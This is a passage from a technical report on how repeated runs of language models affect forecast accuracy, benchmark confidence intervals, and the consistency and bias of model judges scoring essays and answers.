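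The learned weights didn't have to add up to 100%, so they could also correct forecasts that were generally too high or too low. The comparison with the plain mean is therefore partly a test of calibration, although Peng and colleagues' control experiment suggests that recalibrating single models does not generally explain the gains. Learning the weights also requires many resolved questions. Every group had at least 1,000 resolved questions or parts of questions, half of which were used to fit the weights.

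Calibration matters even more in Douven's study. He asked 15 models without search access for probabilities on questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. He fitted weights by logistic regression on 160 older questions and tested them on 94 that resolved after every model's training had ended.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Learned weights | 0.241 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Plain mean | 0.313 |
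| Median | 0.343 |

The learned weights improved on the plain mean by 0.072, but ignoring all 15 models and answering 50% to every question would have achieved 0.063 of that (second row). The models were confidently wrong so often that most of the benefit could have come from moving their forecasts toward 50%. The weighted forecast beat the plain mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, which fits this explanation, since such a correction makes forecasts slightly worse on many questions and much better on a few.

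Douven instead emphasizes diversity. Models whose errors were less like the others' tended to get larger weights, positive or negative, with a correlation of 0.48, while accuracy made almost no difference. But with only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 could be due to chance. He also found a simple formula that did nearly as well as the learned weights and used only two models, Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku:

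forecast = 1 / (1 + e^−(g − h))

Here g is Gemini's probability and h is Haiku's. The formula gives 50% whenever the two agree, even if both are certain the event will happen, and its result always stays between 27% and 73%. It scored 0.243 on the 94 questions. A formula like this may exploit a real difference between two models, but it would be a bad way to combine informed forecasts. For models that search and score around 0.13, a plain mean is a much safer starting point.

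### Several estimates in one reply

Asking for five estimates in a single reply looks like a cheap alternative to five calls. The estimates are not independent, though, because the model has already written the first when it produces the second. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (November 2026) includes an example about Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher. The model had to say how likely it was that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Asked for one number, it said 2%. Asked in a separate call for five estimates with weights, it wrote:

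| Estimate | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The weighted average is 1.925%, almost exactly the single answer. The ascending list looks more like a range built around one estimate than five separate attempts at the question, so the spread within such a list is a poor substitute for the spread between separate calls.

The same study tested the format with four models on problems with exact answers. Some problems required Bayes' rule, and others required calculating the combined success rate of two groups, described in terms of either successes or failures. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

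| What the prompt asked for | Bayes problems | Group problems |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| One estimate after step-by-step arithmetic | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Five estimates | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.5 | 2.1 |

Asking the model for weights increased the error by 2.75 points on the Bayes problems and 2.05 points on the group problems. It also increased the gap between answers to the success and failure versions of the same problem by 3.88 points. These increases occurred because the request changed the estimates themselves. Using the weights instead of a plain average of the same five estimates changed each of the three measures by less than 0.07 points.

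Weights can matter more for stronger models. In a small preliminary set of Bayes problems, Claude Sonnet 5.5's weighted averages were off by 0.9 points, while plain averages of the same estimates were off by 5.9. A likely reason is that a model that can calculate the exact answer has to add other numbers to fill the list, and it gives those numbers less weight. Asking such a model for one answer would work better.

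Writing five estimates almost eliminated the error on the group problems, perhaps because it gave the models more room to calculate. But step-by-step arithmetic worked at least as well on those problems and far better on the Bayes problems. These results may not carry over to forecasts of future events, because a forecast has no exact answer to calculate.

A single reply can also give the probabilities of several different outcomes. For problems with three possible outcomes, exactly one of which must be true, the models' average error was 8.7 points when the prompt required the three probabilities to add up to 100%. It fell to 7.4 points when the prompt dropped that requirement and the experimenter rescaled the numbers afterwards. Asking about each outcome in a separate call, again with rescaling, gave 7.0 points, but the small advantage over a single call could easily be chance.

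## What tournaments and benchmarks show about single runs

Most prize winners surveyed after a forecasting tournament for AI systems had averaged several forecasts. Metaculus has run such tournaments since 2024. Participants enter bots, programs that look up news, query language models and submit forecasts without human help. In the last quarter of 2024, 44 bots competed on 402 questions. Thirteen makers of bots with above-average scores answered a survey afterwards, and ten of them had called a model repeatedly and taken the mean or median of its forecasts.

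The top bot, built by software engineer Phil Godzin, ran GPT-4o three times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet five times on each question. It dropped the two most extreme forecasts and averaged the other six. Godzin suspected that much of the bot's success came from a different step, which grouped related questions to make their forecasts consistent.

Metaculus compared 19 prize winners from the second quarter of 2025 by the techniques they used. Those who averaged forecasts scored 1,799 points more than those who did not (95% interval 1,017 to 2,582), after an adjustment for how many questions each bot answered. The only technique associated with a larger difference was testing a bot on custom questions (2,216 points), but bot makers had interpreted that survey item in different ways.

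*AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus's review of its own analyses, reports that 86% of the surveyed winners of the fall 2025 tournament averaged forecasts. By spring 2026, averaging was no longer associated with higher scores. Metaculus's *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best?* gives a correlation of −0.19 between averaging and a bot's score, across 41 bots. This small sample makes the 95% interval wide, from about −0.47 to +0.13, so averaging could still have a small positive link with scores.

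### Why winners' habits don't show cause

The 76% figure has no comparison group. If 76% of the losing bots also averaged, averaging would not be associated with winning. Later surveys included few losers to compare. For example, Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* for fall 2025 received answers from 29 prize winners and only 10 other bot makers.

The 1,799-point difference does have a comparison group, but makers who average may also spend more on models or test more carefully. The size of the difference suggests that factors like these contributed. Over 348 questions, it comes to about 5 points per question, on a scale where a bot's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of its forecast divided by its rivals' typical forecast. If the right forecast is 20%, and a bot forecasts 13% half the time and 27% the other half, averaging would gain it about 1.6 points per question.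 To gain 5 points, its forecasts would need a spread of about 12 percentage points instead of 7, which is more than most of the average spreads measured for current agents.

Surveying only winners probably biases the comparison the other way. A bot needed some other strength to win a prize without averaging, so the winners that didn't average were probably better in other respects than typical bots that didn't average.

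Survey correlations also change a lot between seasons. Setting a maximum and minimum for forecasts correlated at +0.48 with score among winners in fall 2025, but at −0.03 among the surveyed bots in spring 2026. Metaculus tested 33 features that spring, and none was significant after a correction for the number of tests.

Metaculus could test averaging directly with its own bots. It enters dozens in each tournament, all with the same basic prompt but different models. Each bot makes five forecasts per question and submits a combination of them. If Metaculus also scored the five forecasts separately, it could measure how much combining them improved the score, without any additional model calls.

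Repeated runs can also help by making it more likely that a bot submits a forecast at all. One bot maker in the 2025 survey reported that about 30% of individual runs failed on numeric and multiple-choice questions. If failures are independent, all five runs fail only 0.2% of the time. Tournament rankings sum points over all questions, so a good bot loses points whenever it misses one. The 1,799-point comparison adjusts for missed questions, so this benefit should not explain that result.

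### How much of a score is luck

Murphy's breakdown of absolute errors for twelve versions of a forecasting agent shows roughly how much luck affects a published score. An earlier section gave the rounded shares, and the full table covers 23,853 usable runs. Its last column here converts each part into a standard deviation.

| Source | Sum of squares | Share of variance | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
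| Differences between questions | 877.6 | 62.2% | 19 points |
| Differences between versions | 38.1 | 2.7% | 4 points |
| Residual | 494.3 | 35.1% | 14.5 points |

The 2.7% comes from comparing versions of one agent, so it doesn't show that the choice of system hardly matters. A comparison of very different systems would probably give a larger share, and even the differences between these versions were far larger than chance would produce.

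The residual combines noise between runs with differences in how well each version suits particular questions. Averaging more runs reduces only the noise. The variance among each version's five runs would separate the two, but Murphy's table combines them.

For a benchmark score, the useful split is between question noise and run noise. Let Q be the variance between questions in a system's expected score, and R the average variance between runs on the same question. If the system answers N questions K times each and every run gets its own score, then

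variance of the average score = (Q + R/K) / N

Extra runs reduce only the second term, while extra questions reduce both. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to coding tests. Repeated runs can reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1 + R/Q.

In one study, 16 models attempted each of 99 programming problems five times. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and by 23% for the most variable one. On average, a model either passed or failed all five attempts on about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation to average out. The models ran at a low temperature of 0.3, and repetition would probably be more useful at a higher one.

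For forecasts, the figures from Alur and colleagues in an earlier section imply a run noise of about 0.046 in Brier score (the square root of R). Suppose the question noise is 0.18. Then Q = 0.0324 and R = 0.0021, and 200 questions give these standard errors:

- one run per question: √((0.0324 + 0.0021)/200) = 0.0131
- ten runs per question: √((0.0324 + 0.0002)/200) = 0.0128

Using the same 2,000 calls for single runs on 2,000 questions would reduce the standard error to 0.0042.

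### Comparing systems on the same questions

Question noise partly cancels when two systems answer the same questions, because a hard question usually lowers both scores. The comparison then uses the difference between the two scores on each question. Its variance is

(D + (R₁ + R₂)/K) / N

where D is the variance between questions in the difference between the systems' expected scores, and R₁ and R₂ are the two systems' run noise. Suppose both systems have the noise levels above, and their expected scores have a correlation of 0.9 across questions. Then D = 2 × 0.0324 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.0065, a tenth of what it would be with separate sets of questions. The table gives the standard error of the difference between their Brier scores.

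| Questions and runs per system | Different questions | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, one run each | 0.0186 | 0.0073 |
| 200 questions, ten runs each | 0.0181 | 0.0059 |
| 2,000 questions, one run each | 0.0059 | 0.0023 |

Comparing systems on the same questions reduces variance far more than running each system ten times. It also makes repeated runs more worthwhile, because sharing questions doesn't cancel run noise. Run noise's share of the variance in a single-run comparison rises from 6% with different questions to 39% with the same questions.

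More runs per question still can't make up for too few questions. If the true difference is 0.005, reducing the standard error to half that takes about 1,700 shared questions with one run each, and about 1,000 even with unlimited runs.

The best number of runs per question depends on how much a new question costs relative to a run. For a single system's score, Zhou and colleagues give this number as √(R × question cost / (Q × run cost)). If a question costs as much as 40 runs, the formula gives about two runs. The same reasoning gives about four runs of each system when comparing two systems on the same questions.

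Comparing systems on the same questions also removes the bias that arises when one system gets easier questions. Murphy's agent scored 73.3 on an index where higher is better, and xAI's Grok 4.20 agent scored 70.5. But Grok had answered only the first of two sets of questions, and the second set was easier for Murphy's agent. On the first set alone, Murphy's agent led by only 1.4 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.51).

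ForecastBench has this problem when it compares models with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The superforecasters answered a fixed set of questions in mid-2024, and models now answer different ones. ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the comparison is not head-to-head. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the result, but its point is correct.

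Separate confidence intervals for two models can make the difference between them look less certain than it is, because they ignore the correlation between the models' scores. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for time series forecasting models, therefore gives intervals only for pairwise comparisons.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* for 2026 shows that comparing separate intervals can hide a consistent difference. Its bot based on GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 with high reasoning effort and 4.6 with the standard setting, and the two 95% intervals just overlapped. But the bot with higher effort won in all eight pairs that Metaculus tested. If effort made no difference and the eight results were independent, that would happen once in 256 times. The results are not fully independent, because all the bots answered the same questions.

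The order of the top bots in that tournament was much less certain. The ten leading bots had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9, with intervals about 9 points wide, and Metaculus concluded that none of them was clearly better than the others.

### What the intervals include

For many benchmarks, researchers calculate confidence intervals with a bootstrap. They draw a random set of questions from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. They do this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. *TerraBench* (2026), a test of agents that work with climate and other Earth data, resamples whole tasks, while *The Copier Line*, an August 2026 outside analysis of ForecastBench, resamples questions.

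Alur and colleagues also resample questions, following ForecastBench. Their interval includes ordinary run noise, although they warn that resampling questions does not account for uncertainty over the model's outputs. Each question's score includes the noise from its own run, so the observed scores have variance Q + R/K, and resampling the questions captures both terms. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about single runs on coding problems.

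Such an interval can't separate the two terms. In the 200-question example, the standard error of 0.0131 describes how the score might change with new questions. If someone reran the same questions, the standard error would be √(0.0021/200) = 0.0032. Estimating that second figure requires repeated runs.

Zhou and colleagues ran each model five times on 99 problems, giving 495 results per model. An interval that treated these as 495 separate problems was about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for predicting a rerun of the same 99. With suitable intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in their ranking were too close to tell apart.

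The same mistake can occur when one run produces several forecasts. Murphy's 400 questions had 791 outcomes, because some covered the same quantity on several dates. If the agent misreads a data series during a run, all of that run's forecasts for the series may be wrong. Murphy resampled whole questions when he tested changes to his agent, but individual outcomes when he compared it with outside systems. The intervals for the outside comparisons are therefore probably too narrow.

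The bootstrap also doesn't account for chance events that affect many questions at once, such as a search service failing for an afternoon. Detecting their effect would require repeating the whole benchmark on another day.

### The average score and the score of the average

A benchmark that runs a system several times can report two different results. It can score each run and average the scores, which shows how well a single call does. Or it can average the forecasts first and score the result, which shows how well a user would do by averaging the same number of runs. Suppose two models each answer five times about an event that doesn't happen:

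| Model | Five forecasts | Average score of the runs | Score of the averaged forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% | 0.110 | 0.090 |
| B | 32% every time | 0.102 | 0.102 |

Model B is better for someone who asks once, and model A is better for someone who averages five answers. If this pattern held across a benchmark, the two kinds of report would rank the models in opposite orders.

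In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of an open model, each with a different scoring rule as its reward, and sampled five forecasts from each version for each of 965 questions. Their main results average the scores of the individual forecasts, and they report the median forecast's score separately. In their bootstrap, they resample questions and keep each question's five forecasts together.

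According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, ForecastBench's standard bots don't combine forecasts, while Metaculus's combine five. Only Metaculus's bots have access to current news. A model's results on the two benchmarks therefore measure different things, even apart from the difference in scoring.

The difference between a single run and an average can be large enough to affect close comparisons. On one set of ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues' complete system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.1110, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Before calibration, averaging ten runs had improved the system's score by 0.0042 over a single run. That is more than its 0.0034 lead over the superforecasters, so a single run might have scored slightly worse than they did.

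ForecastBench's main metric can hide the gain from averaging forecasts if someone calculates the metric in the wrong order. The benchmark now uses the Brier Index, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* explains. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. Alur and colleagues' improvement in Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140 raises the index from 65.6 to 66.2. But if someone calculates the index for each question and then averages across questions, the gain disappears, because the index on a single question is 100 minus the absolute error in percentage points, which averaging forecasts can't improve.

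### What to publish with a score

A published forecasting score should come with:

- the number of distinct questions, and the number of outcomes if some questions have several
- the number of runs per question, how the system combines them, and how it treats failed runs
- the average score of the individual runs and, if the system averages, the score of the averaged forecast
- the run noise, R
- the difference from each main rival on the same questions, with an interval that resamples whole questions and keeps their runs together

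Two runs per question are enough to estimate R. The estimate is the average, over all questions, of half the squared difference between the two runs' scores. For example, a question with scores of 0.04 and 0.09 contributes 0.05²/2 = 0.00125. At Murphy's price of about 12 cents per run, a second run on 200 questions would cost $24.

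## What repeated scoring shows about models as evaluators

Unlike forecasts, essays and chatbot replies have no later outcome to check them against, so developers often ask a model judge to score them or to pick the better of two. The model's judgments vary between calls, as forecasts do.

A model's score behaves much like a stated probability, and averaging repeated scores reduces noise in the same way. However, a score of 7 out of 10 isn't an estimate of how often anything happens, so nobody can check its calibration against events. Researchers usually compare it with a person's score instead, which may also be wrong.

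A verdict such as "A is better" is closer to a single Yes or No than to a probability estimate, so the share of A verdicts over many calls measures the judge's consistency, not the probability that A is better. For example, a judge that picks the longer answer every time will be perfectly consistent even when the shorter one is better.

Papers use "flip rate" for two different measures of disagreement between repeated verdicts. Suppose ten runs give eight verdicts for A and two for B. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, counts the runs that differ from the majority verdict, which gives 20%. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, counts the pairs of runs that disagree, which gives 16 of 45, or 36%.

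### Judges at temperature zero

In September 2026, Ayyagari tested four judges at temperature zero, running each ten times on the same comparisons. The judges compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer on two standard benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. The table shows how often two runs disagreed.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
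| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

On both benchmarks, the noisiest judge was about forty times as unstable as the steadiest, but most verdicts never changed. On Arena-Hard, Gemini changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of comparisons, and 39.6% of pairs of runs disagreed on those comparisons. Multiplying the two figures gives the 4.94% in the table. For every judge, the disagreement rate on comparisons where its verdict changed was between 34% and 40%, so the judges differed almost entirely in how many such comparisons they had.

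The figure of about 40% depends partly on how Ayyagari selected the close calls. A comparison counts as a close call only if its ten runs don't all agree, so at least 9 of the 45 pairs of runs, or 20%, must disagree. If every split from 1–9 to 9–1 were equally common, the average disagreement would be 41%. Haiku's consistency may also be partly an artefact, because the cloud service could have returned some stored answers instead of running the model again.

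Verdicts vary more at higher temperatures. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarizes earlier tests in which repeated verdicts agreed more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. Yagubyan ran two older OpenAI judges 50 times at temperature 1 on 29 pairs of answers chosen to be close in quality. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority. A few pairs with nearly even splits raised this average, and the medians for the two judges were 4% and 6%. The order of the answers also varied between calls, so these figures include any effect of order.

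In Yagubyan's data, it took 11 votes from the judge for their majority to match the 50-vote majority 95% of the time. This only shows how many calls it takes to find the judge's usual verdict for a given prompt. A second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested.

Adding a second judge can reveal problems that rerunning the first can't. Ayyagari listed 15 expected orderings, such as a newer model beating an older one from the same company. Gemini reproduced 12 of them in all ten runs, but only 8 held in every run of every judge. Of the four lost when the other judges were included, one failed in only a single run, by Sonnet 4.5. For the other three, at least one judge usually picked the opposite winner.

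In one of these cases, only the Gemini judge ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above the open model Qwen3-235B, while all three Claude judges preferred Qwen. Gemini may favor its own answers, or the judges may differ in how they treat answers cut short by a length limit. Gemini gave the same result all ten times, so repeating its judgment did not reveal that the other judges disagreed.

### Steady scores that are wrong

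The clearest evidence that repeated scoring can make a biased estimate more precise comes from essay marking. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an August 2026 audit, fixed its hypotheses and tests before collecting any data. Twelve LLM judges each scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000, at a temperature of 0.7.

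Llama 3.3 scored the essays 30 points higher than people did on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. The other ten models also scored them lower, by 23 to 148 points. All the models' correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, because subtracting 189 points from every score doesn't change a correlation. The human scores came from essay-correction websites that don't document their markers, so the true standard is uncertain, but the 219-point gap between Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 doesn't depend on it.

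Every judge scored every essay three times, so Sunkavalli could divide the variance of the scores into parts. The last column gives each part as a standard deviation.

| Source | Variance | Share | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay topic | 836 | 3.5% | 29 points |
| Essay | 13,716 | 56.7% | 117 points |
| Judge | 4,048 | 16.7% | 64 points |
| Judge and topic | 245 | 1.0% | 16 points |
| Judge and essay | 3,471 | 14.3% | 59 points |
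| Repeated scoring | 1,877 | 7.8% | 43 points |

The "judge" row covers each judge's overall harshness. The "judge and essay" row covers a judge's tendency to favor or mark down a particular essay, beyond its overall harshness. Only the component in the last row changes when the same judge scores the same essay again.

As an estimate of the average score that many such judges would give, a single score has an error variance of 4,048 + 245 + 3,471 + 1,877 = 9,641, or a standard deviation of about 98 points. Averaging five scores from one judge reduces only the last term, which lowers the standard deviation to 90 points. Averaging one score from each of five judges divides the whole sum by five, which lowers the standard deviation to 44 points. But the twelve judges averaged 88 points below the human scores, and adding more judges with the same tendency would not correct that.

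Sunkavalli measured reliability as the share of variance that lies between essays, the same kind of measure as the 96% share in the study of CFOs. With the average figures in the table, a single score has a reliability of 13,716/(13,716 + 1,877) = 0.88. Nine judges reached the target of 0.80 with one score, and the other three reached it with two.

As in that study, the share depends on how much the items differ, so a judge whose repeated scores had a spread of 58 points would still reach the target. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a reliability statistic was 0.52 and would have been the same for a scorer that made no errors.

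For Sonnet 4.6, the average of three scores had a typical error of 243 points. If the variance between its repeated scores was about average, unlimited repetition would reduce this error only to 242 points. Adding 189 points to every score would reduce the error to 153 points.

Temperature caused much of the variation between repeats. When Sunkavalli repeated part of the test at temperature zero, the repeat variance fell by 38% to 100%, depending on the judge. Average harshness changed by no more than 9 points. Lowering the temperature therefore makes a judge more consistent without extra calls, but leaves its bias almost unchanged.

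Comparing a judge with human scores helps more. Correcting each judge by its average gap from the human scores on ten essays reduced the panel's typical error from 191 points to 167, and using 100 essays reduced it to 160. Such a correction can stop working when the model changes, as Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did.

### When averaging scores does improve accuracy

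Averaging looks much more useful when a judge only has to choose between answers. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) used 1,753 requests with four responses each, one of which was known to be the best. GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off, scored each response from 1 to 10. The best response scored highest 71.7% of the time with single scores and 81.5% with averages of eight scores.

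Averaging eight scores cost only five times as much as using one, because the service charged once for reading the prompt. Averaging three scores achieved about 70% of the gain from averaging eight. Even at temperature zero, averaging raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%.

This result is compatible with the essay audit because a constant bias does not affect how one judge ranks responses. If the judge takes two points off all four responses, the best one still wins. Random noise shifts each score by a different amount, so averaging it out can change which response is chosen.

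Ties explain much of the gain. Lail and Markham counted any tie for first place as an error, and single scores from 1 to 10 often tie. The tie rate fell from 20.4% with one score to 4.5% with eight. If every tie had been between the right response and one other, breaking ties by coin toss would have raised accuracy to about 82% with one score and 84% with eight, a difference of only 2 points. The real difference is probably larger, since some ties must involve more responses or leave out the right one.

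Other changes were cheaper. Adding one sentence about what to look for, such as valid reasoning in a mathematics answer, raised single-score accuracy by 3 points at almost no cost. Eight scores from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 84.8% accuracy at 1.3 times the cost of one GPT-5.4 score. The gain from averaging may be smaller for judges that reason before scoring.

The variation among the eight scores was a weak warning of mistakes. Its AUC for identifying wrong choices was only about 0.60.

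### Changing the prompt instead of repeating it

In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) asked six judges to check whether an AI system had called the right software tools in the right order. They compared the judges' scores with those of a program that had the correct sequence, on a scale where 100 meant perfect agreement.

Varying the temperature between 0.3 and 1.0 changed one judge's agreement by at most 0.6 points. Asking that judge to score each criterion separately, instead of giving a free-form assessment, raised agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points. With a different judge and system, scoring each criterion separately raised agreement by 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones.

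These figures don't directly compare the effects of wording and resampling. The separate scores used a different answer format as well as different wording. The temperature test compared averages over thousands of records, which can hide changes in individual scores.

Another test shows an error that resampling would preserve. When judges had no reference answer, the prompt told them to start from full marks. Starting from half marks instead improved agreement on hard tasks by no more than 1 point for the three stronger systems, but by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest. The original instruction had led judges to give the two weakest systems' mistakes too much credit in every sample.

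*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* provides a closer comparison, with prompts that shared the same task and answer format. Three judges scored 141 responses for safety. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and differences in how the judges scored particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording had almost no effect on average, but it shifted different judges' scores in different directions, which added 12.4%.

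Noise between repeats contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the benchmark's average score. It was large for individual responses, but averaging over 141 responses removed most of it. Using three judges and three prompts, with no repeats, cut the standard error by 49% with nine calls per response instead of one. A larger design with five prompts and eight repeats used 120 calls per response and cut the standard error by only another 5%.

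Leaving out these sources of error makes confidence intervals too narrow. With 2,000 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt contained the average across all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. With more matches, the interval narrowed around that judge's biased estimate.

Averaging three judges' ratings over five prompts also raised agreement with human voters, from 67.0% to 72.5%. But combining judges does not always help. In Verma and colleagues' hardest tests without a reference answer, six judges combined scored 79.5 and the best one alone scored 79.8, probably because the judges made many of the same mistakes.

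### Reversing the order

Suppose a judge compares essays A and B on a scale from +2, meaning the first is much better, to −2, meaning the second is much better. Let q be its preference for A over B, and b its preference for whichever essay comes first. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) describes the two results as:

A first: q + b  
B first: −q + b

Half the difference between the judge's scores in the two orders is q, its preference between the essays, and half their sum is b, its bias toward the first position. If the judge answers +1 in both orders, q is 0 and b is 1, so it favors the first position regardless of which essay is there. Asking a hundred times with A first would give a very precise estimate of q + b, which still includes the bias.

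The cancellation fails near the ends of the scale. If q is 2 and b is 1, the first answer would be +3, but the judge can only give +2. The second answer is −1, so half the difference is 1.5 instead of 2.

Some contradictions between the two orders are ordinary noise. If an unbiased judge picks A with probability p in either order, the two verdicts contradict each other with probability 2p(1 − p), just as two repeats in the same order would. As with rewording, repeating each order helps separate the bias from this noise.

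If a judge must choose a winner, noise alone can't change its choice in more than 50% of pairs when their order is reversed. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), reversing the order of two summaries changed the winner in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) allowed ties in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* and found inconsistencies in 25% to 76% of pairs across three small models.

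A judge can be very repeatable and still have a strong position bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the steadiest judge in Ayyagari's study, but *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that the model strongly preferred the second position when comparing summaries. Among the 908 pairs where order affected its judgment, it chose the second position both times in 794 and the first position both times in one. Ayyagari always put the reference answer first in the main tests, so a similar bias would have raised every candidate's win rate, and repeating the comparisons in that order would not have revealed it.

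*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compares two ways of repeating a score: rotating the order in which the rubric lists the possible scores, and keeping one order throughout. Model judges scored each item ten times with each method. Rotating the order gave better agreement with people in 8 of 12 comparisons, and the other four were inconclusive. Only judges with a strong position bias benefited.

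Averaging a judge's choices over both answer orders keeps position bias from favoring either answer, but it doesn't recover the sensitivity to quality lost to that bias. Suppose a judge would choose the better of two answers 62% of the time without any bias (log-odds of 0.5). A strong preference for the first position adds 3 to the log-odds when the better answer comes first and subtracts 3 when it comes second. The judge then picks the better answer 97% of the time in one order and 8% in the other, which averages 52%, barely above chance. *OSCAR* (2026) warns that such a judge can look insensitive to quality even after averaging both orders, and estimates the position effect separately to correct for this.

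### Ranking many systems

Someone who ranks systems needs accurate averages, and averaging over many items already removes most of the noise between repeats. With the 43-point spread from the essay audit, scoring 977 essays once each leaves 43/√977 = 1.4 points of noise in the average.

*ListQA* (2026) also shows that average scores vary less than individual ones. A judge rescored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. Each model's overall score changed by at most 0.0017, far less than the gaps of 0.027 or more between the models. Yet 10% to 14% of individual answers received different scores across runs.

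As with forecasting benchmarks, using extra calls to score new items usually helps more than repeating old ones. In Ayyagari's study, six of the nine neighboring pairs in Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking were too close to separate. All six would have remained so even if Gemini had been perfectly consistent, because there were too few prompts. Repeats matter more when judges are noisy or models are nearly tied. Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in more than half of all pairs of runs.

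If the same judge scores every system, its overall harshness doesn't affect the ranking, but a preference for one system can. This is a good reason to use a judge from another company.

### Deciding one case

A decision about one essay has no other essays to average over. Suppose the pass mark is 600 and an essay deserves 620. ENEM scores come in steps of 40, so imagine that an unbiased judge gives these scores:

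| Score | 560 | 600 | 640 | 680 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |

The essay's scores average 620, with a spread of 41 points, close to the 43 in Sunkavalli's audit. If the essay is scored once, it wrongly falls below the pass mark of 600 20% of the time. Adding the probabilities of every combination of five scores with a mean below 600 gives a failure rate of 9.6%, so averaging five scores roughly halves the risk.

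If the judge scores 40 points too low, which was about the average bias of Llama 4 Maverick in the audit, every score in the table drops by 40 and the long-run average becomes 580.

| Judge | Wrong with one score | Wrong with the mean of 5 | Wrong with the mean of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, averaging 620 | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| Too harsh, averaging 580 | 50% | 81% | 98% |

Repeated scoring by the harsh judge makes the wrong decision more likely, whereas a single noisy score gives the student an even chance of passing. A user should therefore check the judge against human scores near the pass mark before repeating the scoring. Once the bias is small, repeats help most for essays that first score close to 600, since an essay that scores 800 is unlikely to fail on a second reading.

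Calibration doesn't make every judge accurate enough to decide alone. At a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays in the audit, judged against the human scores. After a correction based on 100 human-scored essays, wrongful fails dropped to 10%, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong.
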